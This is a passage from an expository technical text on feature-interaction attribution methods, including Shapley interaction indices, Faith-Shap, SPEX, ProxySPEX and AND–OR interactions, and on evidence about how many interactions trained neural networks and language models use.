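$$\phi_1 = 1 + \tfrac{4}{2} - \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{7}{3}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{4}{2} - \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad \phi_3 = -\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

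The additive function $\tfrac{7}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{2}{3}x_3$ has the same output and attribution as $f$ at this input. But removing $x_2$ lowers $f$ to 1 and the additive function only to 5/3. Removing $x_3$ raises $f$ to 5 and the additive function to 11/3.

Trained language models have large interactions too. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) examined a network that rates film reviews in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. In a sentence promising that lovers of whodunits "won't be disappointed", the interaction due to the negation was 78% of the total change in the score. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) found a strong positive interaction between "never" and "forgot" in a review that begins "I have Never forgot this movie" (*Faith-Shap*). Both words look unfavourable on their own.

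### Why the function does not settle the division

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for a given baseline, the Möbius terms are the only complete list of interactions that meets a few modest requirements. Two of these are that the terms sum to the change in output and that a feature the function ignores takes part in no interaction. The list has $2^d$ entries for $d$ features, but an attribution has only $d$, so attribution also requires a rule for dividing the joint terms among individual features.

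The Shapley value splits a joint term equally among its features because its symmetry requirement gives equal scores to features that play the same role. If features can only be present or absent, every feature in a joint term plays the same role, since removing any of them removes the term. For continuous inputs, the roles can differ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $x_1^{100}x_2$ at the input (2, 2) with a baseline of 0, where the output is $2^{101}$. The Shapley value gives each input half. Integrated gradients divides a product in proportion to the exponents, so $x_1$ gets 100/101 and $x_2$ gets 1/101.

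Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the second division much more equitable. It is more useful for understanding the effect of small changes, because raising $x_1$ by 1% raises the output by 170%, while raising $x_2$ by 1% raises it by only 1%. The even split is better for understanding the effect of removing an input, because setting either one to 0 eliminates the whole output. Both divisions add up to the same total, and the function gives no reason to prefer one question to the other. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think there is probably no single best method, and they recommend choosing one to suit the application.

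### Scoring pairs as well as single features

An explanation can avoid some of this by also scoring pairs of features, but it then needs a rule for terms that involve three or more features. When only single features get scores, the Shapley value is the only method that meets four requirements: linearity, symmetry, a score of zero for features with no effect, and efficiency, meaning the scores sum to the change in output. Tsai and colleagues stress that many different indices meet all four once pairs get scores too. The three best-known indices are based on different choices.

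The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens proposed in 1999, measures how much the presence of one feature changes the contribution of another, averaged over the possible sets of other features. It assigns each pair inside a three-way term half of that term. The shares of the three pairs add up to one and a half times the term, so the index violates efficiency, the requirement that shares sum to the total being divided.

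Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index so that the scores for features and interactions add up to the total being explained. If the explanation stops at pairs, a single feature gets only the effect it has when all others are absent, and the index splits each higher-order interaction equally among the pairs it contains. A three-way interaction thus gives a third of its value to each of its pairs.

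Faith-Shap chooses the scores that best predict the model. For any set of features $S$, the scores of its features and pairs should sum as closely as possible to $v(S)$. Tsai and colleagues find the scores by weighted least squares, requiring an exact match when all features are present and when none are. In their solution, half the value of a three-way term is added to the score of each pair in it, and a sixth of it is subtracted from the score of each single feature.

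The three formulas give the following scores for $f$. The Möbius row also has a three-way term of −2, which the other formulas redistribute.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_1, x_2$ | $x_1, x_3$ | $x_2, x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius terms | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3, with the three-way term |
| Shapley interaction index | 7/3 | 4/3 | −2/3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 3 |
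| Faith-Shap | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The three indices have different definitions, so the score for $x_3$ alone is negative in one, zero in another and positive in the third. Shapley-Taylor reproduces $f$ exactly when one feature is present but is off by 2/3 when two are. Faith-Shap is off by 1/3 in both cases, which is the smaller error overall.

Methods can also disagree on the sign of a pair's score. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people working on a task. One person alone earns nothing, and a group of two or more earns 1 per member minus 0.1 for every pair in the group, because some pairs do not get along. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the example. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, since nobody earns anything alone, and divides the full group's earnings of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. Each pair gets +0.1, as if people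 worked better together. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair exactly 0.

This example favours Faith-Shap, but Dhamdhere and colleagues give one that favours Shapley-Taylor. In a majority vote among three people, any two votes are enough to win, but one is not. The Möbius terms are 1 for each pair and −2 for all three. The Shapley interaction index therefore gives each pair $1 - 2/2 = 0$, which they consider a serious fault because the function is all about interaction. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ⅓. Faith-Shap's formula also gives each pair 0, with ⅓ going to each voter, so it has the same fault, if that is a fault.

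### What counts as absent

All these calculations start from $v(S)$, so they depend on how someone fills in the missing features.

Whether two inputs interact depends only on the function. *Can I trust you more?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) says that a group of features interacts if no sum of functions, each leaving out one of the features, can reproduce their joint effect. This definition doesn't use a baseline, but the size of the interaction and the effects of the single features depend on which baseline is chosen. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with the function $w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at the input (3, 4), where $w$ is a constant.

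| Baseline | Constant | $x_p$ alone | $x_q$ alone | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | $w$ | $w/2$ and $w/2$ |
| (1, 1) | $2w$ | $-4w$ | $-3w$ | $6w$ | $-w$ and 0 |

With the second baseline, the interaction is six times as large, one input's contribution changes sign, and the other's becomes zero. In general, if $k$ features in a product like this have the wrong baseline, one joint term can become as many as $2^k$ terms.

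Ren and colleagues call the first baseline correct because it gives the simplest account, and they propose learning baselines on that principle. To compare the usual choices, they measured how much of the original interactions survived masking and how much new interaction the masking created, so lower scores are better. Replacing pixels with their average value scored 0.30 on MNIST digits, better than zeros (1.17) or blurring (0.42). On CIFAR-10 photographs, the average scored 0.80, the worst of the three. The learned baselines scored best on both datasets, with 0.22 on MNIST and 0.12 on CIFAR-10, as one would expect because they were chosen to keep interactions few. Preferring the simplest account is a sensible convention, but it doesn't settle which income value a bank should use to represent having no income information.

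For text, researchers must choose how to remove a word. Tsai and colleagues deleted it, while Dhamdhere and colleagues kept its place and set the numbers representing it to zero. Deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad", which is an ordinary remark, but deleting "bad" leaves "not", which few reviewers would write alone. Setting a word's numbers to zero produces an input that doesn't represent any word. Interaction scores from the two methods therefore measure different things, even for the same model and sentence.

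The choice of baseline can also affect how hard interactions are to estimate. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a surrogate to a network that classifies molecules, each represented as a graph, and uses the surrogate to compute Shapley values and pair interactions. The network's output had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across the possible subsets when removed nodes took average values, and about 6.5 when every entry for a removed node was set to 1. The surrogate's Shapley values stayed close to the exact ones under every baseline, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.976 (1 would be perfect agreement up to scale). For pair interactions, the similarity was about 0.87 with averages or zeros and 0.72 with ones.

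Even after someone has fixed $v(S)$, the number of interactions depends on the terms used to write it down. The Möbius transform builds a function from ANDs. Another common choice is parity, which records whether the number of 1s in a set of inputs is even or odd. Let $s_i$ be 1 when $x_i = 0$ and −1 when $x_i = 1$. Then

$$\text{AND} = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - s_1 - s_2 + s_1s_2), \qquad \text{XOR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - s_1s_2).$$

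With two inputs, AND has one Möbius term and four parity terms, counting the constant, while XOR has three Möbius terms and two parity terms. With ten inputs, AND has one Möbius term and 1,024 parity terms, while a function that outputs 1 for an odd number of 1s has 1,023 Möbius terms and two parity terms. A claim that a model has few interactions therefore needs to specify the kind of term. Search methods differ in which kind they look for. SPEX, for instance, looks for parity terms.

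### Combinations that never occur

Interventional SHAP combines values from different people's records. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that, with census data, this can produce a record of someone who has never married but whose relationship status is "husband". Nothing in training makes the model's output on such a record sensible, yet the output is included in the average like any other.

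The interventional method that Chen and colleagues describe computes a marginal expectation, and their observational method computes a conditional one:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

where $\bar S$ contains the features outside $S$.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested marginal and conditional filling-in on a problem with a known answer. They generated records with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the records, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. They trained a detector that found every outlier, and counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five highest scores. With marginal filling-in, a quarter of the explanations were wrong with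 very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong with the most noise. Conditional filling-in had a far lower error rate. Marginal filling-in did worse because it created many outliers itself by splicing together normal records with different hidden values.

In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues took a network that predicts income from census data and trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. The new network's marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, while the conditional explanations of the two networks were similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal values can hide discrimination. The zero may still correctly indicate that the network no longer uses the sex column, but it doesn't show that other columns can stand in for sex, which an auditor would want to know.

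Conditional filling-in can produce nonzero interaction terms even for a linear model, which has no interactions. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$ and a second column, which the model ignores, always equals the first. Both columns average 0, and this applicant has 1 in each. Knowing either column, or both, gives an expected output of 1, so the Möbius terms are 1, 1 and −1. The interaction of −1 reflects only a property of the data, which is that the second column adds no information once the first is known. With marginal filling-in, the terms are 1, 0 and 0.

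Conditional expectations do not fully solve the problem of manipulation either. According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), someone can still distort conditional Shapley values, even accurately calculated ones, by changing the model's output on inputs unlike the data. Estimating conditional distributions also takes a lot of computation when there are many features. *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for R and Python, still favors conditional values over marginal ones, partly because the model's output on implausible combinations of features has little practical relevance.

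### Attributing an attribution

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) start from an existing attribution and measure how much of each feature's score is due to the other features. They keep feature $i$ present, mask different subsets of the others, and recompute $i$'s attribution each time. They treat this attribution as the payoff of a game among the other features and use the Shapley value to give each other feature $j$ a score $\varphi_{j \to i}$ for its influence on $i$'s attribution. The attribution that remains when all other features are masked is $i$'s own effect. This effect and the scores $\varphi_{j \to i}$ add up to $i$'s original attribution.

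For the function $f$ above, $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 7/3 when all three features are present. This value is 1 when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both masked, 3 when only $x_2$ is added back, and 1 when only $x_3$ is added back. Averaging the changes over the two orders in which $x_2$ and $x_3$ can be added credits 5/3 to $x_2$ and −1/3 to $x_3$. Together with the 1 for $x_1$ itself, these credits sum to 7/3. An applicant could learn from such a breakdown that most of the score for debt is due to the late payments.

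Baniecki and colleagues prove that, if the original attribution is a Shapley value, adding the two directions for a pair gives the Shapley-Taylor score. Here that is $5/3 + 5/3 = 10/3$, as in the table. With Shapley values the two directions are always equal, so the method adds little to Shapley-Taylor. They can differ when the original attribution uses gradients or attention. For $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 4/3, of which 1/3 is due to $x_2$, and gives $x_2$ a score of 2/3, all of it due to $x_1$. An earlier method, integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice and attributes an effect of 4/9 to $x_2$ alone, although $x_2$ has no effect without $x_1$.

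The main benefit is that attribution methods designed for transformers, which previously scored only single tokens, can now also score pairs. Baniecki and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches text to images. They arranged four pictures in a grid and measured how much of an explanation connected each object's name with the right picture. Ordinary attention-based methods scored 0.25, the same as chance, because a score for one token can't show which word goes with which picture. The new method scored 0.90. Two existing interaction methods, which are a fairer comparison, scored 0.79 and 0.86 and took much longer to run. For the language model Gemma 3, the evidence is a small set of prompts. In one, "pulmonary" mattered more to the output when "embolism" was present, but "embolism" would have mattered more without "pulmonary".

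The breakdown can be no better than the attribution it starts from. One simple attribution method multiplies each input by its gradient. For $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1), its scores sum to 4, although the output is 2. The new method divides this total exactly, so its parts also sum to 4. The new method also relies on masking, so the choice of baseline matters here too, although switching masking strategies made little difference in the CLIP experiments.

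### When an even split is good enough

The best argument for the Shapley value's even split is that it solves the Faith-Shap problem for single features. If each feature gets only one number, and sums of those numbers should predict the output for every subset, Shapley values are the best choice under a weighting that gives the most weight to subsets with almost none or almost all of the features. Symmetry is also a good argument if someone must divide a joint result, such as the cost of a shared project, and no participant has a better claim than another.

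People who ask for explanations usually have a different problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic formulation doesn't suit the proposed uses, and advises against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Predicting the effects of removing inputs, on average, is one such setting, and deciding which columns of a model to inspect first may be another. For the refused applicant at the start of this section, debt and late payments each get ½, which correctly identifies both as relevant. But clearing the debt would remove the whole problem, so it would be a mistake to infer from the ½ that it would remove only half.

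Shapley values are a fit to the model's outputs on the subsets, so anyone who has those outputs can check how good the fit is. For $f$, the values account for 72% of the variance in the output over the eight subsets, and Faith-Shap's pair scores raise that to 97%. Shapley values account for a third of the variance for AND and none for XOR. Reporting the percentage of variance explained beside the scores would show users when an even split leaves out most of what the model does.

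## How many interactions do trained networks use, and can they be found?

A function of three inputs has eight Möbius terms, and a person can read them all. Each further input doubles the number, so a review of $n = 100$ words has $2^n$, or about $10^{30}$. Keeping only the subsets of one to five words still leaves 79,375,495. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for methods that go through these subsets one by one, such as Faith-Shap, at about 20 inputs.

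These counts are only upper limits on how many interactions a network could use. If nearly all the terms are close to zero in trained networks, a short explanation exists, and the difficulty is finding the large terms without computing the rest.

### Finding the large terms

The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" has six words, so it has 64 masked versions, in which each word is either kept or replaced by a mask token. SPEX runs the model on some of these versions and records a score for each. For a film review classifier, the score is the raw output for "positive". For a model that writes answers, the score measures how likely the model is to give its original answer to the masked prompt. Masking "never" leaves "fails to impress" and turns the score negative. According to Kang and colleagues, additive methods give "never" and "fails" a positive score each and do not show that the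 two words work as a pair.

SPEX writes any score in the parity terms from the previous section, with $s_i = 1$ if word $i$ is absent and −1 if it is present:

$$f = \sum_{k} F(k) \prod_{i \in k} s_i,$$

with one coefficient $F(k)$ for each subset $k$ of the words. This is the Fourier transform over subsets. Kang and colleagues prefer it to the Möbius transform, which amplifies small random variations in the model's output.

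Computing a coefficient exactly requires running the model on all $2^n$ masked versions, but a few runs can be enough if most coefficients are near zero. In a simplified example, the sentence's score is $2s_{\text{never}}s_{\text{fails}} - s_{\text{impress}}$. We draw two random groups of words, say A = {acting, never, impress} and B = {Her, acting, fails}, and run the model four times.

| Words present | Score |
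|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Group A: acting, never, impress | −1 |
| Group B: Her, acting, fails | −3 |
| Words in only one group: Her, never, fails, impress | 3 |

Adding and subtracting these scores in four patterns gives four sums, or bins. Each bin combines the coefficients of 16 of the 64 subsets, grouped by whether a subset has an odd or even number of words in A and in B. The pair {never, fails} has one word in each group, so it falls in the odd–odd bin, whose value is $(1 + 1 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2$. "Impress" falls in the odd–even bin, whose value is $(1 + 1 - 3 - 3)/4 = -1$. The other two bins are 0. Both coefficients come out correctly because each is the only nonzero coefficient in its bin. If 30 of the 64 coefficients were large, the bins would mix several of them and the method could not separate them.

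The value 2 could still belong to any of the 16 subsets in its bin. To find out which, we can repeat the four runs with "never" switched, so that it is absent where it was present and present where it was absent. A coefficient changes sign if its subset contains "never". Here the bin goes from 2 to −2, so the subset contains "never". Switching "acting" leaves the bin at 2, so the subset doesn't contain "acting". Testing one word at a time would take 1,000 repeats for a 1,000-word text, so SPEX switches groups of words together. The sign then changes only if the subset contains an odd number of the switched words.

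The groups come from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code that adds check digits to a message so that the receiver can locate a few wrong digits. SPEX treats the words in the hidden subset as wrong digits in a message of zeros, and the signs as the check digits. Kang and colleagues used a code that corrects five errors, which needs about 55 repeats for 1,000 words. The basic form of the decoding always succeeds if the words in the subset and the misread signs total at most five.

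In practice SPEX uses three independent groupings with 256 bins each. After identifying a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from every grouping, which can leave another coefficient alone in its bin. The sum of all the terms SPEX finds is a surrogate that predicts the score for any mask. Fixed formulas convert this surrogate into Shapley values, Möbius terms or the other indices.

### How much the large terms explain

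Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT, a small language model trained further to classify sentiment, using 160 film reviews. They also tested it on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, using 100 questions from each of two reading tests, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the input features are sentences. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a passage, and the input features are words.

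Faithfulness here is the share of the variance in the model's score that a surrogate predicts on 10,000 new random masks. The additive column below shows the higher faithfulness of two methods, LIME and the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all subsets equally. The pairs column shows the faithfulness of a surrogate fitted with a term for every word and every pair of words.

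| Task | Inputs | Additive | All pairs | SPEX | Terms SPEX found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 209 |
| Reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews | 128–255 words | 0.63 | – | 0.82 | 114 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 | 36 |
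| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 | 73 |

For short reviews, pairs account for most of what an additive explanation misses, but the reading tests depend more on larger groups. With 8 to 15 sentences, scoring triples as well as pairs raises faithfulness from 0.63 to 0.77, and adding groups of four raises it to 0.84. In one 128-sentence HotpotQA example, the largest three-way interaction that SPEX found was between the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

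SPEX ran the model from 16,128 times for the shortest inputs to 43,008 times for the longest. For inputs of up to 14 words or sentences, there were more runs than possible masks, so a good fit on those inputs is weak evidence that SPEX searches well.

The last column also doesn't show that long reviews use fewer interactions than short ones. With 256 bins in each grouping, SPEX can't separate many more than a few hundred large terms, and the variance it fails to explain grows from 3% to 29% as the reviews get longer. That unexplained variance may come from a few large interactions that SPEX missed or from thousands of small ones, and in the second case no short list of interactions would be faithful.

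Faithfulness in this sense is also measured on texts with about half their words missing. SHAP gives such texts little weight in its fit, which partly explains why it scores −17 on the longest reviews, far worse than always guessing the average would.

A better test of an interaction is to edit the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered trolley problem, where the trolley heads away from the five people on the track. The model should have agreed that you should not pull the lever, but it disagreed 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little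 difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate almost to zero.

This is good evidence that the familiar wording triggered a memorised answer, but it doesn't prove that the effect needs all four words. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have had the same effect. The small Llama model got the same question wrong about as often, but SPEX found different interactions in it, including one between "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting the sentence with those words, which only offers an extra reason not to pull the lever, raised the model's accuracy from 12% to 21%.

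### Large interactions come with their subsets

Tens of thousands of runs are practical for DistilBERT but not for a large commercial model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by using a regularity in the terms that SPEX finds. If a model has a large coefficient for {never, fails, impress}, it usually also has large coefficients for the pairs of words in that set.

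To measure this, they took the $k$ largest interaction coefficients and, for each one, calculated the share of subsets formed by removing one feature that were also in the top $k$. On 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, the average was above 80% for every $k$ they tried. A stricter measure, which requires every smaller subset to be in the top $k$, fell as $k$ increased. Both measures used SPEX surrogates, fitted until they explained more than 90% of the variance, so any interactions that SPEX systematically misses are left out.

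The regularity depends partly on the choice to use parity terms. An AND has a parity term for every subset of its inputs, so an AND of five words has 32. These are all of equal size, so the AND would score 100% on this measure. A model that used only a handful of ANDs would therefore produce the pattern that Butler and colleagues found, and a list of 200 parity terms may correspond to far fewer ANDs.

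ProxySPEX uses the pattern by fitting gradient-boosted trees to the masked outputs. A decision tree splits the masks by whether one word is present, then splits each part by another word, and so on. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. A tree's first split is on a word that improves the prediction on its own, and later splits are on words that matter in combination with it. This makes trees good at learning functions like $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, in which each interaction builds on a smaller one.

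The Fourier coefficients of a tree can be computed exactly from its splits. If a tree splits on word $i$, and a subset $k$ has coefficient $v_L$ in the left branch and $v_R$ in the right, the whole tree has coefficient $(v_L + v_R)/2$ for $k$ and $(v_L - v_R)/2$ for $k$ with $i$ added. ProxySPEX adds up the trees' coefficients and keeps the largest. On the reviews and captioned images, about 200 coefficients were as faithful as the full set.

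Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than additive scores from the Lasso, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster than SPEX for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

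The trees do badly when an interaction has a large coefficient but none of its subsets do. The simplified sentence above is a small example, since {never, fails} has a large coefficient and neither word has one alone. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on an artificial function made of ten random five-way parities.

### Interactions between attention heads

The same search works on the parts of a network, such as the attention heads that work in parallel within each layer of a transformer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Butler and colleagues treated heads as the features and switched them off by setting their outputs to zero. They used the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history as the score.

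The researchers worked on three neighbouring layers at a time, 96 heads in total, and tried 5,000 random subsets. This took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. In layers 1 to 3, the heads contributed almost additively. In layers 14 to 16 and 30 to 32, interactions, mostly between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the effect. When the researchers used the surrogate to choose which heads to remove, the reduced model answered new questions more accurately than one pruned with an additive fit or one that kept the best of 5,000 random selections.

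Because the early layers are nearly additive, additive scores for their heads would lose little. But 96 heads are less than a tenth of the model's 1,024, and the experiment couldn't detect interactions between early and late heads because it never varied them together. It also covered only one school subject, and other tasks may use other combinations of heads.

### The claim that a few interactions are the network's logic

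Kang and colleagues use sparsity to make a search feasible. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the bolder claim that a small set of interactions faithfully represents a network's detailed reasoning on a given input (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*). Their interactions are either ANDs, which take effect when all their inputs are present, or ORs, which take effect when at least one is. In an example from *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the words "laws", "of" and "motion" together add 0.41 to a language model's score for "acceleration".

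The group's argument relies on two theorems. One is the matching theorem, under which the interactions sum to the network's output on every masked version of the input. This holds for any function, including a table of random numbers, as it does for plain Möbius terms. Having so few large terms could distinguish a trained network from an arbitrary function.

The sparsity theorem states that, for an input with $n$ variables, the number of AND interactions larger than a threshold $\tau$ grows no faster than $n^{\xi}/\tau$, where $\xi$ is usually between 1.9 and 2.2 in practice. That is far slower than $2^n$. The theorem assumes that the network has no interactions of very high order, and that its average confidence falls steadily, but not too steeply, as more inputs are removed. The first assumption rules out many interactions from the start, so the theorem doesn't explain why they are absent.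 The bound also grows roughly with the square of the input's length, so the list of interactions for a long document may still be too long to read.

Measured counts are more useful. Zhang and colleagues give 50 to 150 interactions per input as typical. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce a language model's outputs on all masked versions of an input. For one of their multiple-choice questions, with 13 words in the question and options, that is about 500 to 800 of 16,384 interactions. This is a compact description of 8,192 outputs, but it is too long to be a readable explanation of one answer.

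The AND–OR description also allows more choices than a plain Möbius transform. The group splits each output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the total size of the interactions. This can make the list much shorter, since an OR of ten words takes 1,023 terms to write with ANDs alone. But there are twice as many terms as outputs, so many different lists fit the outputs perfectly, and the only reason to prefer this one is that it is short.

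### Which interactions networks learn

Ren and colleagues tracked the order of interactions (the number of inputs involved in each) while networks trained on images, film reviews and 3D shapes. An untrained network's interactions are mostly of medium order, random and unrelated to the task. In the first phase of training, low-order interactions replace these. In the second phase, the network gradually adds higher-order interactions, starting at about the time its error on new data begins to exceed its error on the training data. The researchers conclude that high-order interactions are a sign of overfitting.

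They explain the second phase by treating training as a regression with noise that fades. The interactions at a given moment are

$$\hat{w} = \bigl(J^\top J + 2^n \operatorname{diag}(c)\bigr)^{-1} J^\top J\, w^*, \qquad c_T = 2^{|T|}\sigma^2,$$

where $w^*$ contains the interactions of the finished network, $J$ records which interactions each masked input triggers, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise level. The term $c_T$ acts as a penalty that doubles with each additional input in $T$. While the noise is high, only low orders survive, and higher ones appear as it falls. The resulting curves match the measured ones closely. However, the researchers took $w^*$ from the trained network and chose $\sigma^2$ at each stage to give the best match, so the theory describes the order in which interactions arrive but can't predict which ones will.

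Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern in language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained further on a narrower dataset. Within about the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled. After that, they mostly gained new interactions of the same kind. The interactions that lasted throughout were mostly low-order and were more likely to appear in other language models.

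A related result seems at first to contradict this. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks have strong interactions of low and high order and weak ones in between. But they use "order" for the number $m$ of other inputs that are present while they measure the interaction of a pair:

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \text{average over } |S| = m \text{ of } \bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr].$$

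The bracket is the sum of the Möbius terms for all sets made up of $i$, $j$ and any subset of $S$. A network with only pairwise interactions would have the same value at every $m$, so a strong effect at large $m$ can occur even when the terms are mostly low-order.

Deng and colleagues found the dip in image classifiers, small language models such as BERT, and networks that process 3D shapes or tables. Interactions were strong when fewer than a tenth or more than nine-tenths of the other inputs were present, and weakest when about half were. The pattern appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and stayed.

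Their explanation is that a half-full context can take many different forms. With 12 inputs, a pair has one empty context and one full one, but 252 contexts of five inputs. If the training signals from different contexts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel. Under this assumption the strength of learning is proportional to

$$\frac{n - m - 1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}},$$

which for 12 inputs is 11 with no context, 0.38 with half and 1 with all of it. The curve fits the measurements after the researchers replace $n$ with a much smaller effective number of inputs.

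The same cancellation could affect the measurement. $I^{(m)}$ is an average over contexts, so it can be small even when a pair interacts strongly, if the interaction's sign differs between contexts. The dip may therefore mean that joint effects vary across half-masked inputs rather than that they are absent. Varying effects would be harder to explain to a reader than absent ones, because no single score would describe the pair.

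### Interactions that change with the prompt

If interactions represent a model's reasoning, trivial changes to the prompt shouldn't alter them much. Qin and colleagues tested this on 50 open language models with up to 72 billion parameters. They kept each multiple-choice question the same but changed details of the surrounding template, such as separators and letter case ("ANSWERS" for "Answers"). When the model's answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and approximate size. Most large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

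The sensitivity measure runs from 0, if no interaction changes, to 2, if every interaction vanishes or changes sign. The models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. The lowest score is equivalent to every interaction changing by a factor of more than four. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Including an example in the prompt or training the model further on instructions also reduced sensitivity. These factors mainly stabilised low-order interactions, which were already the most stable, and did little for high-order ones.

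Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' internal patterns are unreliable. Part of the instability may come from the Möbius transform itself, which computes an interaction among $k$ words by adding and subtracting $2^k$ outputs. Ren and colleagues prove that if those outputs carry independent noise, the interaction's variance is $2^k$ times that of a single output. If changing the template shifted each masked output slightly and at random, a two-word interaction would typically shift twice as much as a single output, and a ten-word interaction 32 times as much. High-order interactions would then look unstable in any model. Under either explanation, an auditor who lists a model's high-order interactions under one template can't expect to find them under another.

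### One input at a time

All these counts describe a network's behaviour on masked versions of a single input. A list of 100 interactions for one review may explain the network's outputs on nearly all masked versions of that review, but the next review needs its own list. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which interactions often recur across inputs and across networks. If this holds widely, the combined list for a whole network might be manageable. But a language model must have many interactions for rare phrases and facts, and nobody has counted them.

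The evidence also comes mostly from small cases. The training experiments on images used ten patches chosen at random from each picture, so each picture had only 1,024 subsets to examine. SPEX and ProxySPEX handled much longer inputs, but their systematic tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues studied larger models, but on short questions.

An accurate list of interactions does not by itself show how a network reasons. Ren and colleagues warn, when discussing older surrogate methods, that matching outputs cannot guarantee the same inference patterns. The same objection applies to their interactions, which are also derived from outputs. In the clock-arithmetic network, the input features are two numbers, so each question has only three interaction terms besides the constant. Together with the constant, these terms reproduce the output perfectly. Yet a complete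 list for all 12,769 questions would not show the sines and cosines that the network uses to compute its answers.

An interaction also doesn't have to correspond to a concept. The patches that Ren and colleagues describe as a dog's snout make sense to a person, but a patch of fur, a corner of the sky and part of a fence could also meet the mathematical definition of an interaction. Butler and colleagues more modestly present their method as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, before other methods examine how the model computes with them.

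### Prompts of a million tokens

SPEX's longest inputs had about 2,000 words. Leading language models in 2026 accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some accept a million, about 500 times as much. The number of runs SPEX needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so with the same settings, a million tokens would take about 78,000 runs, just under twice as many as 2,000 words. But each run would process a million tokens, so explaining one answer would require processing about 78 billion tokens. The settings would probably also be inadequate, since 256 bins already left 29% of the variance unexplained at 2,000 words.

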